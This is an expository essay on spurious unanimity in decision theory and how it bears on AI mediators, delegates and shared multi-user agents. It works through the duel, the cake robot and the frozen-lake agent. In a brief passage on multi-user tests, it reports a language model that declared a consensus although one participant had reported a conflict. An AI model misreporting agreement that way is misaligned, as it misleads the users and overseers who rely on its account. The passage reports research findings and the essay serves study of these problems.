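# Spurious unanimity: when an AI serves parties who agree for conflicting reasons

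## What spurious unanimity is

Spurious unanimity occurs when parties agree on an act only because their conflicting reasons cancel out. The term dates from 1997 and belongs to decision theory and welfare economics, where it names an objection to the seemingly indisputable rule that if everyone concerned prefers one option to another, the preferred option should be chosen. The subject now matters in practice because developers build AI systems that broker agreements between people, serve several people at once or bargain on one person's behalf. For all of these systems, a shared "yes" is the natural signal to go ahead, but it is unclear how much that "yes" is worth when the parties gave it for contradictory reasons.

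The standard example is a duel from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004). Two gentlemen agree to fight at dawn, although either can back down. If they fight, one will win and the other will die. Each man values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and losing at −5, so the two men rank the three possible results in opposite orders.

Decision theorists describe such a case in terms that go back to the statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book set out the standard model of choice under uncertainty. An *act* is an option, here fighting or backing down. A *state* is a way the world may turn out, here which man would win if they fought. The act and the state together determine the *outcome*. A *utility* is a number that represents how much a party values an outcome.

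| | The first man would win | The second man would win |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | 1 to the first man, −5 to the second | −5 to the first man, 1 to the second |
| Back down | 0 to each | 0 to each |

The table doesn't show how likely each man thinks each state is. A party's *forecast* is the set of probabilities it gives to the states, which the technical papers call a "belief" or a "prior". An act's *expected utility* for a party is the sum, over all the states, of the outcome's utility times the probability the party gives that state. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of consistency conditions chooses as if maximizing expected utility, with a single forecast and a single utility scale (apart from the choice of zero and unit). This theorem lets an analyst separate a preference into what the party wants and what it expects.

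Suppose the first man puts his chance of winning at *p*. Fighting is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−5) = 6*p* − 5 to him, and backing down is worth 0, so he fights only if he rates his chance above 5/6, or about 83%. The same calculation applies to the second man. Gilboa and colleagues suppose that each man rates his own chance at 85% or more. At 85%, each expects a small gain of 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10 from the duel, so both favor it.

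Only one of them can win, though, and the chances they give themselves add up to 170%. If either man convinced the other of his estimate, the other would withdraw, because a 15% chance of winning makes the fight worth −4.1 to him. At even odds, it is worth −2 to each. The men agree to fight because they disagree about both which result would be good and which result to expect.

This case challenges the *ex ante Pareto principle*: if every party prefers one act to another ex ante, meaning before anyone knows how things will turn out, the joint decision should too. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) notes that economists and social choice theorists widely accept the general principle. It then turns to a known difficulty, that the principle can force the joint decision-maker to copy a single party when forecasts differ. In the duel, the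 principle requires society to rank fighting above not fighting, since both men do. Gilboa and colleagues find no compelling reason for society to adopt a ranking formed in this way.

### The argument from reasons

The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin makes the fullest case against the Pareto principle in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*. He wrote the paper for a conference in March 1997, and it influenced the field for almost two decades before *Economics and Philosophy* published it nearly unchanged (Mongin 2015). Mongin distinguishes *genuine unanimity*, in which the parties share both a preference and their reasons for it, from *spurious unanimity*, in which they share the preference but their reasons conflict. He holds that spurious unanimity has no normative force.

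He reasons from the position of an observer, someone such as a policymaker who has to judge on the group's behalf. The argument has three premises:

1. The observer needs a reason for ranking one option above another.
2. The bare fact that people prefer an option is not such a reason.
3. The observer contributes nothing of her own. Her reasons must come from the parties' preferences and from the parties' reasons for those preferences.

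By the second premise, the parties' preferences alone give her no reason, so any reason she has must come from the parties' reasons. When those conflict, she can choose between them only with a rule of arbitration, and by the third premise she has none. She therefore has no reason to endorse what everybody wants.

Most people who resist this argument will resist its second premise, and Mongin spends a good part of the paper on it. He thinks that the Pareto principle gets its appeal from two related ideas. One is democratic sovereignty, the idea that what citizens jointly decide is legitimate. But deciding differs from preferring, since voters can elect a president unanimously for tactical reasons even though some of them would rather have had somebody else. The other is the idea that an act which makes everyone better off deserves support. But people can prefer what is worse for them, as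 when a smoker prefers to go on smoking even though stopping would on the whole be better for him. Without these two ideas, all that remains is the fact that people prefer the act, and Mongin does not think this fact binds an observer. Someone who believes that the free choice of competent adults carries its own authority can still say that the duellists may fight. On Mongin's distinctions, that is a claim about who gets to decide, and it gives an outsider no reason to think the duel is a good idea.

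Whether unanimity is spurious depends on what counts as a reason. Either duellist might say he wants to fight because he expects to get what he wants. Described that way, the two men have the same reason and their unanimity is genuine. Mongin admits this dependence, and accepts that other ways of defining reasons might turn some of his cases into real agreement. He replies that expected utility theory sets the standard where it applies. The theory recognises two considerations in favour of an act, the probabilities of the states and the utilities of the outcomes, and the duellists are opposed on both. His reply is fair within that theory, but it makes the verdict depend on a particular account of rational choice.

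The argument does not depend on anyone having made a mistake. Mongin assumes ideally reflective people who can state and defend their reasons, and he traces the problem to how those reasons are distributed across the group. Each duellist may have arrived at his 85% with great care. The argument also does not show that the act is wrong. When the reasons conflict, the observer's deliberation has no determinate result, so she is not committed to the opposite preference. Similarly, Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society should not cite the two men's agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel should not take place. An observer with independent grounds for or against an act may still use them.

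Doubts about unanimity under uncertainty predate 1997. Gilboa and colleagues point out that in 1968 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa described a panel of experts who might all prefer one option while their averaged utilities and probabilities favoured another. Some welfare economists, known as the ex post school, had also given up the unanimity principle for cases where forecasts differ. Mongin added a more direct reason for giving it up, which requires very little of the observer beyond having reasons.

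His own example is gentler than the duel. A poor country, L, has old crafts, farming that does little damage to the land, and peaceful customs. Its neighbour across the river, T, is growing fast and has sacrificed its traditions and its environment for modern comforts. An international organisation will build a bridge between them as soon as the people of L agree, so cost is not an issue. Everyone in L wants the bridge, but for conflicting reasons. One group expects it to bring in so many goods, people and techniques from T that the old way of life will disappear within a generation, which this group longs for. The other group treasures that way of life and thinks L is too small to interest T's businessmen, so it expects the bridge to make life a little more convenient for the poor without threatening the old ways.

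Mongin concludes that the organisation should not use this agreement to justify funding the bridge. Whatever happens after the bridge opens, one of the groups will not get the result it wanted. The organisation may still have good reasons to build if, for instance, it has studied trade across similar borders and formed a view about which future is more likely and whether that future would be welcome. But then it is relying on its own study rather than on the groups' agreement. The example also leaves out some features of the duel that might distract a reader. Nobody in L is fighting, nobody has to die, and the two groups could live side by side for years without discovering that they wanted the bridge for opposite reasons.

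The same pattern can occur when a group chooses a voting rule. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a body about to vote on an amendment. Some members want it to pass, the rest want it to fail, and each camp believes that more than two-thirds of the members are on its side. When someone proposes a two-thirds rule, everyone supports it because each camp expects it to produce the result they want. A chair would therefore be wrong to take the unanimous vote as proof of the rule's merits.

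### Why such cases are plentiful

The duel needs quite extreme forecasts, which might suggest that spurious unanimity is a curiosity. Mongin gives a general recipe that needs much less. Take two parties and two outcomes, *c* and *d*, such that the first party prefers *c* and the second prefers *d*. Take an event *E* that the first party thinks likelier than not, while the second thinks it likelier not to happen. Now compare two acts:

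- Act *a* brings about *c* if *E* happens and *d* if it does not.
- Act *b* brings about *d* if *E* happens and *c* if it does not.

For either party, the expected utility of *a* minus the expected utility of *b* simplifies to a product:

[P(*E*) − P(not *E*)] × [U(*c*) − U(*d*)]

where P stands for that party's probabilities and U for its utilities. For the first party both brackets are positive. For the second party both are negative, and the product of two negative numbers is positive. Both therefore prefer *a*, always, whatever the exact figures. If the first party gives *E* a 60% chance and the second gives it 40%, and each values its favourite outcome at 1 and the other at 0, then each expects 0.6 from *a* and 0.4 from *b*. The algebra makes literal what it means for two disagreements to cancel out.

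The recipe applies when the parties are on opposite sides of 50% about some event. In Savage's model, such an event can be constructed whenever their forecasts differ, because the model lets one divide any event of positive probability into smaller events in any proportion. Suppose one person gives rain tomorrow a 30% chance and another gives it 28%, and both agree that a wheel has a 30% chance of stopping on red whether or not it rains. Let *E* be the event that it rains, or that it stays dry and the wheel stops on red. The first person gives *E* a probability of 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.51, and the second gives it 0.28 + 0.72 × 0.30 = 0.496. They now disagree about whether *E* is likelier than not, so the recipe applies. Any difference in forecasts, together with one pair of outcomes that the parties rank in opposite orders, is therefore enough to generate cases, and Mongin shows that there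 are infinitely many.

This result covers all conceivable acts, including bets on weather and coloured wheels, so it cannot be used to estimate how often the few options in a real negotiation include one that the parties agree on for conflicting reasons. It does suggest that the risk grows with the number of options tried, and an AI that redrafts terms until both sides accept can try a great many. This point about AI is an inference from the theory, not a measurement from a working system.

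Mongin also suspected that the problem would arise beyond the expected utility model, in any theory that treats wants and expectations as separate reasons for acting. Recent work supports him in at least one case. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), two politicians share a set of possible forecasts instead of a single one, and their consensus can still be spurious. This might happen because a cautious person may judge an act by whichever forecast in the set is worst for her own interests, so two people with opposed interests will use different forecasts.

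### Where an AI meets the problem

An AI can stand in three different relations to parties who agree, and the place of Mongin's observer shifts with each.

An *AI mediator* helps parties reach an agreement without representing any of them. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) includes a company using one between two quarrelling employees among the everyday uses of agents. In Hale and Gratch's *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), 164 people played a seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey, against a buyer played by a language model. The mediator was either a neutral language model or a human novice, and some disputes had no mediator. Each seller first divided 100 points among the issues (the refund, two hostile reviews, the apologies), and the mediator could see both sides' points. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared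 with 7% for the human novices. When the two sides cared about different things, sellers also did better with the AI than with a human mediator. The two sides' combined score was higher with the AI too, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Points of this sort record what each side wants but not what it expects. That hardly matters in the jersey dispute, because neither side has to predict the outcome of a refund that the seller simply pays. But suppose the mediator had proposed a referee, who would read the original listing and award a full refund if the buyer was right and none if the seller was. The buyer is convinced that the wrong jersey came in the post, and the seller is convinced that the buyer misread the listing. Both might well accept, because each would expect to win, and their agreement would have the same structure as the duel. The proposal could still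 be sensible if the referee was good, but the fact that both sides accepted it would not be further evidence in its favor.

An *AI delegate* negotiates or acts for one party, alongside or against others. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from an advisor, which proposes moves for its user to accept or reject, and a coach, which comments on moves the user has drafted. In the study, 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with access to each kind of help in turn. More people preferred the advisor (44%) than the delegate (19%), but only access to the delegate significantly raised a group's total gains. The paper attributes the difference to users who altered or ignored good suggestions when they had the chance. Removing the human from the loop helped in trading chips with fixed private values, but when a deal depends on an uncertain future, that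 human may be the only one in a position to question why the other side is so keen.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) removed that human. Agents running on the company's Claude models haggled over the belongings of 69 employees and closed 186 real deals, worth just over $4,000, without asking anyone for approval. (Anthropic says it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way.) The agents worked only from an interview of less than ten minutes with each owner about what to buy and sell, at what price and in what negotiating style. One man ended up with a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. In Anthropic's sequel, *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books after talking with their owners for about five minutes each. They traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about their owners. When Anthropic compared the books in pairs, agent and owner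 preferred the same one in 61% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. These gaps concern taste, which is easier to ask about than a person's other reasons. If two agents agree on a sale because one owner expects an old bicycle to last for years and the other expects it to collapse within the month, neither agent has the job of noticing, and nobody else does unless whoever runs the marketplace takes it on.

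A *shared agent* acts for several parties under one policy, so the same system is both the observer and the one that carries out the decision. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 language models in office scenarios. In one, a chief executive orders a halt to a project that an engineer wants to continue. Leading models often failed to keep their priorities stable when users' aims conflicted. In the formal model behind the tests, the agent picks the act with the highest weighted sum of the users' utilities, subject to rules about authority and privacy. Each user has a utility function and some private information, but no separate forecast. If a designer sets each utility to how strongly the user favours the act, and every user favours *a* over *b*, then *a* has the higher weighted sum under any positive weights. Where the rules permit both acts,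 such an agent therefore obeys the ex ante Pareto principle, and no term in the sum can reflect a conflict between the users' reasons. This follows from the formula; the paper tested how models handle open conflict between users, not conflicting reasons behind an agreement.

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) give each party its own forecast. They consider a shared agent whose policy can't be changed to make one party better off without making another worse off, where each party judges by its own forecast. They conclude that the agent must shift its priorities over time towards whichever party's forecast better fits what the agent observes, as if it were settling a bet between the parties.

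## What a shared AI agent does if it follows every unanimous preference

Critch and Russell derive this shift in priorities from little more than unanimity. In their setting, the parties may be people, companies or states, and the agent may be a robot, a web service or even a corporation. The parties must settle the agent's behaviour in advance and then let it run. They do this by choosing a *policy*, a rule that gives the agent an act, or probabilities for several acts, for every possible history of what it has observed and done.

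A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no change to it would help one party without hurting another, with each party judging by its own forecast. A policy fails this test if every party prefers the same alternative, so a designer who honours every unanimous preference among policies must choose a Pareto-optimal one. Pareto optimality doesn't determine how the benefits are divided. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier paper with the same central result, Critch (2017) notes that a machine that serves one party and disregards the other is also Pareto-optimal.

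Critch and Russell add an assumption they call critical, that the parties have common knowledge of the policy and of each other's forecasts. This means that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. The assumption excludes a party who would reconsider on learning the other's forecasts, because each has already adjusted to them as far as seems right and still disagrees.

### The cake

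Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake for them. It can give the whole cake to either of them or cut it in half. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but they disagree about what colour it will be. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance it will be red and a 10% chance it will be green, and Bob's probabilities are the reverse.

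One policy is to split the cake whatever its colour. Another works as a bet on the colour, giving the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green.

| Policy | If the cake is red | If the cake is green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 20 to each | 20 to each | 20 | 20 |
| Betting policy | 30 to Alice, 0 to Bob | 0 to Alice, 30 to Bob | 0.9 × 30 = 27 | 0.9 × 30 = 27 |

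Both prefer the betting policy. The colour would not matter to either of them alone, but under this policy it decides who eats. In Critch's earlier version, Alice and Bob disagree only about whether the robot's sensors will give the cake a red or a green tint, so they can end up betting even on a quirk of the equipment.

### Why fixed weights fall short

A more obvious design would give Alice a fixed weight *r* and Bob a weight of 1 − *r*, and have the robot maximize the weighted sum of their utilities once it sees the cake. Whatever the cake's colour, giving it all to Alice then scores 30*r*, giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*), and splitting it scores 20. The robot therefore gives the cake to Alice if *r* is above 2/3, gives it to Bob if *r* is below 1/3, and splits it if *r* is in between.

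At a weight of exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie, and letting the colour break the tie doesn't help. At 1/3 the tie is between splitting and giving everything to Bob, so Alice can't expect more than 20. At 2/3 the same limit applies to Bob. Critch and Russell go through these cases to prove that every fixed weight leaves at least one party with less than the 27 that the betting policy offers.

A weighted sum can go against a plan that Alice and Bob both preferred before they knew the cake's colour. Once they see the cake, each simply wants more of it, so they no longer have a unanimous preference to respect. Any act they both favoured at that point would get the higher sum.

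### How the weights move

A Pareto-optimal agent has to keep adjusting the weights by a simple rule:

new weight = old weight × the probability the party had given to what the agent then observed

The agent then picks the act with the highest weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities. It calculates each party's expected utility from that party's own forecast, updated on what the agent has seen. Only the ratio between the weights matters, so they can be rescaled to add up to 1.

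Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3, so Alice gets the cake. If the cake is green, the same arithmetic gives it to Bob, so the rule reproduces the betting policy. The two would prefer an even split in advance only if half a cake were worth more than 27 to each, and the robot would start splitting it at the same point.

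The rule follows from how the parties judge the policy at the start. If the agent can toss a coin to choose between policies, the pairs of expected utilities it can offer form a convex shape, one without dents. Every point on the outer edge maximizes some fixed weighted sum of the two parties' expected utilities. Alice's expected utility is a sum, over everything the agent might observe, of the probability she gives each observation times the utility she expects after it. Her "red" term carries a factor of 0.9 and Bob's carries a factor of 0.1. Once the agent has seen red, it can affect only the red terms, and to maximize their weighted sum it must keep those factors. It is therefore still carrying out the original bargain. The fixed-weight robot drops the factors and so departs from that bargain.

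If Alice and Bob shared a forecast, the factors would be equal and cancel, leaving the fixed weighted sum that the economist John Harsanyi derived in 1955. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises aligning AI by adding up people's preferences, and identifies Harsanyi's theorem, which has unanimity as one of its premises, as the usual technical argument for doing so. The cake example shows how much that argument also relies on a shared forecast, since without one the unanimity premise leads to weights that change.

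The weights can change quickly. Suppose three cakes arrive one after another, all red, and each party believes the original odds apply to every cake independently. Alice had given this sequence a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, and Bob had given it 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Their weights, which started equal, now stand at 729 to 1. If the fourth cake is green, as Bob predicted, the ratio falls only to 81 to 1, and Alice gets that cake as well. Bob would need three green cakes in a row after the three red ones to make the weights equal again. He accepted these terms at the start because he thought there was only a one in a thousand chance that the first three cakes would all be red.

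A party can win this contest with a poor forecast if the other side's is worse. Suppose that 60 of the first 100 cakes are red. Alice's forecast of 90% was far too high, but Bob's 10% was further off. Each red cake multiplies the ratio in Alice's favour by 9 and each green one divides it by 9. After 100 cakes the ratio is 9 to the power of 20, or about 12 quintillion to 1, so for practical purposes the robot works only for Alice.

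Economists had already found something similar in markets. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) studied economies in which people hold different beliefs and consume over a long period. They showed that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, whether a consumer survives in the long run depends entirely on beliefs and on how heavily each consumer discounts the future.

### Why both parties would sign

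When they choose the policy, Alice and Bob each expect 27 instead of 20, so neither has a reason to insist on the even split. Critch argues that parties who refuse to let the weights shift give up gains that both could see.

Critch also has a practical reason for wanting those gains. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), he explained that each side in a negotiation compares the joint plan with what it could get by walking away. If Alice and Bob could each buy a small cake worth 23 to them, they would turn down a shared robot that splits evenly and accept one that bets. Critch has in mind two nations deciding whether to share a very powerful AI system or race to build rival ones, which would leave less time to make either system safe. Critch and Russell also suggest more everyday uses, such as an office assistant controlled by a whole team or a set of robots shared by a family. If joint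 ownership is worth having, there is some reason to favor a policy that makes it more attractive to everyone.

### What the agreement hides

Let *p* be the probability that the cake is red. Alice does better under the betting policy than under the even split only if 30*p* is more than 20, so *p* must be above 2/3. Bob does better only if 30(1 − *p*) is more than 20, so *p* must be below 1/3. No probability meets both conditions, so the agreement fails the common-forecast test, which requires that a single forecast, held by everyone, would make all the parties favour the act. If *p* is 1/2, each of them would expect 15 from the betting policy, 5 less than from the even split.

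The betting policy also produces less total utility. It produces 30, while the even split produces 20 + 20 = 40 whatever the colour. This comparison assumes that Alice's and Bob's units of utility can be added together, which many economists would dispute. The argument from *p* doesn't need that assumption.

The even split is better than the bet for both parties only if *p* lies between 1/3 and 2/3. If the cake is 90% likely to be red, Alice is right to want the bet, but the robot could give her just as much and leave Bob with more. It could ignore the colour and spin a wheel that gives Alice the whole cake 70% of the time and splits it evenly the other 30%. Alice then expects 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 20 = 27, the same as from the bet, while Bob expects 0.3 × 20 = 6 instead of 3. A similar wheel improves on the bet for any *p* above 2/3 and below 1, and one that favours Bob does so for any *p* above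 0 and below 1/3. So unless the colour is certain, the betting policy is Pareto-optimal only when the two parties judge it by different forecasts.

*A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proves a general version of the cake result for markets in which risk-averse people trade claims on future events. If two people disagree about the probabilities and both consume something, no allocation that is Pareto-optimal by their own forecasts is optimal under any single true set of probabilities. In such an allocation, what each person consumes depends on the ratio of the probabilities the two had given to the events that took place. The robot's weights depend on the same ratio. The paper also proves that under an allocation that is optimal by the true probabilities, no one's consumption depends on an event that leaves the total supply unchanged, such as the colour of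 the cake.

Blume and colleagues extend Mongin's spurious unanimity to larger numbers of people. With *N* equal groups and *N* possible states, a proposal can help each group in a different state and harm it in all the others. If each group is sure that its own state will come about, everyone supports the proposal, even though everyone knows that only one group will gain. A shared agent can therefore act on a unanimous request that is certain to leave one of two people worse off, or ninety-nine of a hundred.

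An overseer who rejects the bet may still struggle to choose a replacement. Which wheel improves on the betting policy depends on *p*, and the overseer may know no more about *p* than Alice and Bob do. Blume and colleagues face the same difficulty. In one of their examples, one trader gives a state a 60% probability and the other gives it 40%, and equal consumption beats the market outcome for both only if the true probability is between about 45% and 55%. No single allocation beats the market outcome for both traders under every possible true probability. Blume and colleagues therefore map the range of true probabilities over which a given restriction on trade would help, rather than look for a single best rule.

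### The reply from knowing choice

Alice and Bob can answer that nobody tricked them. Under the common-knowledge assumption, Bob knew that Alice was 90% sure of red, considered that, and still thought she was wrong. He also knew the terms and liked them. Telling him that no shared forecast supports the deal only tells him that he and Alice disagree, which he already knew. His informed consent distinguishes him from someone who has been misled, but whether it is enough to justify acting is a separate question.

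This reply relies heavily on the model's assumption that the parties have common knowledge of their disagreement. Critch doubts that real people often do. He told Filan that, in his experience, when a dispute persists, further conversation can always uncover a confusion, a difference in information or a word the two sides were using differently. Until then, both sides were mistaken about what they disagreed on. If he is right, the people who sign up to a shared agent will often be less like Bob than the theorem requires.

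Critch gives the example of recording a podcast. Suppose the host knows that the recording service is careless with private data, while the guest assumes that it is like most software companies. Both like the plan to record, but the guest has unknowingly made a bet and loses it. A long-running agent could settle a small bet like this at every step, each time reducing the influence of whoever had the worse information. Asked how his research might do harm, Critch described people unwittingly joining a scheme that excites all of them at first and then badly hurts those whose beliefs were wrong. He treats the theorem as a description of what Pareto optimality entails, and partly as a negative result. "I don't think that's how you should do things," he said. He sees a trade-off between getting people to cooperate and treating them fairly, and says he doesn't yet know how to balance the two.

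That is a striking position for the theorem's author to take, and I think it is the right way for a designer to read the result.

 The theorem tells a designer what full deference to unanimous preferences would commit an agent to, and leaves open whether to build one.

### Later work on agents with several principals

Desai, Critch and Russell named the approach in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018) and built a small working agent that moved across a grid representing a frozen lake. The two parties it served wanted it to reach different goals. The first believed that every move would succeed, while the second believed that the ice would make 20% of moves go astray.

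In the first run the ice was not slippery. The agent set off towards the second party's goal, but after eight successful moves it turned towards the first party's. Each success multiplied the second party's weight by 0.8 and left the first party's unchanged, so eight successes cut the second party's relative weight to about 17% of its starting value. In the second run the ice was slippery and the first move went astray. The first party had given this a probability of zero, so its weight fell to zero and could never recover. A party that states its forecast with complete certainty can therefore lose all its influence over a shared agent in one step.

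Desai and colleagues also estimated the reward the losing party would expect at each point in a run, by simulating 100 runs from that point under the party's own forecast. In the first run, the second party's expected reward held up until the agent turned, then dropped sharply. They ran this test because a losing party may be tempted to end the cooperation. Critch and Russell had likewise written that the benefits of such contracts depend on the parties' willingness to honour them after the bets are settled.

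NIPS (2018) accepted the paper and published its reviews. One reviewer doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fairer arrangement, and also doubted that they could state their beliefs precisely enough. Another thought the method discouraged cheating, because a party gains by supplying a model that predicts well, but the cake example shows that a party can sometimes gain by misreporting its beliefs. Suppose the equal starting weights are already fixed, and Alice, who is still 90% sure of red, reports only 50%. If the cake is red, her weight becomes 0.25 and Bob's becomes 0.05, so she gets all of it. If it is green, the weights become 0.25 and 0.45. Splitting then scores 14 and giving everything to Bob scores 13.5, so she gets half. By her real forecast, she now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, up from 27. Bob, by his own forecast, expects 18, less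 than the 20 he would get from an even split. Critch had listed honest reporting among the problems still to be solved.

Some later research studied whether people are honest about what they want. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) models a robot that learns several people's payoffs by watching them act and then maximizes the sum, which gives each person a motive to mislead it. In a second paper that year, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues designed a procedure under which honesty is each person's best strategy whatever the others do. Differences in people's forecasts received less attention. Critch told Filan in 2020 that individual researchers had shown interest in negotiable reinforcement learning, but that there had not been much follow-up work.

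Recent work on language models mostly deals with open conflict between users. Yang and colleagues fix the users' weights and utilities in their tests and leave the general problem of combining preferences to future research. Even with the rules given, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy in carrying out instructions fell from 94.2% when users' requests were compatible to 86.8% when they clashed. In a meeting-scheduling task, Llama-3-70B declared a consensus although one participant had reported a conflict. A model that can mistake an open objection for agreement will probably struggle to notice when users who do agree have contradictory expectations.

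Fixed weights of this kind would stop the robot from betting on a cake it has already seen, but they don't protect against spurious unanimity when the bet is contained in a single act whose result is still unknown, as in the duel.

*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants whose work affects people besides their user, still lists conflicts among several principals as future work. *MPAC* (2026) proposes a protocol for agents that answer to different principals, none of whom has authority over the others. The principals can resolve a disagreement by reaching agreement, applying an arbitration policy they accepted beforehand, or referring the matter to an arbiter. Alice and Bob would never need the arbiter, because they agree on the betting policy from the start.

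Critch told Filan that a designer should generally leave people's preferences as they are, but that beliefs can change when people share information, which his model doesn't account for. He hopes others will design ways for the parties who govern a powerful future AI system to share what they know, so that none loses influence merely because it started with less information.

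## Finding out why each party agrees

Two people who share a forecast and want the same result can agree to a policy as readily as Alice and Bob agreed to their bet on the cake. To tell these agreements apart, an overseer has to learn what each party expects and, separately, how much it wants each result.

Howard Raiffa gave similar advice about his panel of experts. Hild, Jeffrey and Risse quote him in their chapter of Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark's *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (2008). Raiffa would ask the experts about probabilities and utilities separately, and break each issue down until he reached the basic points of agreement and disagreement. He would then adopt what they agreed on, unless it consisted of "compensating aggregates of disagreements".

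### Asking for forecasts and values separately

In the jersey dispute, the buyer and the seller both accept a referee who will award a full refund or none. If the alternative is a half refund today, a mediator could take four steps to find out why they both prefer the referee. These steps follow from decision theory but are not an established protocol for AI mediators.

1. List the events on which the outcome turns. Here they are whether the listing described the jersey that arrived, and whether the referee will read it correctly.
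2. Ask each party privately how likely these events are. A party who hears the other's figure first may drift towards it, or exaggerate to offset it. Suppose the answers imply a 90% chance of a full refund according to the buyer and 10% according to the seller.
3. Ask each party to rank the outcomes. With only two outcomes a ranking is enough, but with three the mediator also needs to know where the middle one sits. It can score a party's best outcome at 100 and its worst at 0, then ask what chance of the best, on a wheel whose odds nobody disputes, would be just as good as the half refund. If each party says 60%, the half refund is worth 60 to each.
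4. Check whether the answers explain the stated preference. The buyer expects 0.9 × 100 = 90 from the referee, and so does the seller. Both figures are above 60, so the answers explain why both accept. They also show that each is counting on a different ruling.

The final check can expose a missing reason. If the buyer had put her chance of winning at 50%, the referee would be worth only 50 to her, and she should have taken the half refund. If she chose the referee anyway, she may want someone independent to confirm that she was right, which the list of outcomes left out, or 50% may not have been her real estimate. Either way, the mediator needs to ask her again.

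An AI delegate that has watched its user make choices for months may still need to ask her questions. Savage's theorem recovers a person's forecast from her choices, but Mongin and Pivato (2018) point out that this forecast is unique only if the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the state of the world in which it occurs. They give the example of a greenhouse effect so severe that it nearly destroys life on earth. An observer would then presumably be indifferent between income distributions that she would normally rank.

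Without that assumption, choices reveal only the product of probability and value. A 20% chance of something worth 30 adds 6 to an act's expected utility, and so does a 10% chance of something worth 60. A farmer who won't pay much for a contract that pays out in a drought may think a drought is unlikely, or may expect to have little use for the money in one. The delegate has to ask him to find out which.

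### Kinds of agreement

The answers sort agreements into three main kinds.

| Kind of agreement | Forecasts | Values | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reasons | Alike | Alike | Two shopkeepers want a longer lease because both expect trade to grow and both want to stay |
| Different values, no clash of forecasts | Alike | Different | One sibling takes the piano and the other takes the car |
| Clashing forecasts | Opposed | Opposed | The buyer and the seller both accept the referee |

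Parties can also want the same outcome but hold different forecasts, often because each knows something the other doesn't.

Even when two parties have opposed forecasts and opposed values, their agreement may not depend on that conflict. Mongin and Pivato illustrate spurious unanimity with two people, A and B, and two possible states. A prospect gives A 20 and B −10 in one state, and the reverse in the other. Refusing it gives both 0. Each person thinks the state that favours them is 60% likely, so each expects 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8 from accepting.

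With these figures, though, they would still agree if either person persuaded the other to accept their forecast. Under B's forecast, A would expect 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10 = 2, and B would expect the same under A's. At even odds, each would expect 5. If the loss were 25 instead of 10, each would expect 2 by their own forecast and −7 by the other's. The reasons conflict in Mongin's sense in both versions, but the agreement depends on the conflict only when the loss is 25. A mediator can check whether it does by repeating the calculation with the forecasts swapped.

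Mongin also describes a conflict of reasons that asking people about their forecasts would not reveal. In a variant of his bridge example, everyone in country L knows that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make life more convenient for the poor. One group, the "cynics", would like to end the old ways without helping the poor, perhaps because they fear that better-off poor people would demand more say in politics. The other group, the "sentimentalists", would like to help the poor and keep the old ways. Suppose each group values the effect it wants at 3 and the effect it dislikes at −1. The bridge is then worth 2 to each group, so everyone supports it.

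Mongin holds that this agreement gives an observer no more reason to act than the agreement over the uncertain bridge, since she could favour the bridge only by siding with one of the groups. He suspects economists resist this conclusion because they are willing to break preferences down into reasons only under uncertainty.

His argument is weaker here than under uncertainty. Neither group is mistaken about what the bridge will do, so no new information could turn either against it, and both will get the package they chose. In many political compromises, each side likewise accepts something it dislikes to get something it wants more. Dismissing all such agreements would mean dismissing a great deal of ordinary bargaining. This leaves open whether agreement without shared reasons has value of its own, but a mediator should at least record these compromises separately from agreements that rest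 on conflicting forecasts, because correcting a forecast can't undo a compromise.

### Why the answers can mislead

Parties may answer strategically. In the cake example, Alice raised her expected utility from 27 to 29 by reporting a 50% chance of a red cake when she believed 90%. A *scoring rule* discourages this by charging people according to the probability they reported and what then happened. Under the quadratic rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, the charge is the square of the gap between the report and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes *p* and reports *r* expects to pay:

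*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when *r* equals *p*, so honesty costs least.

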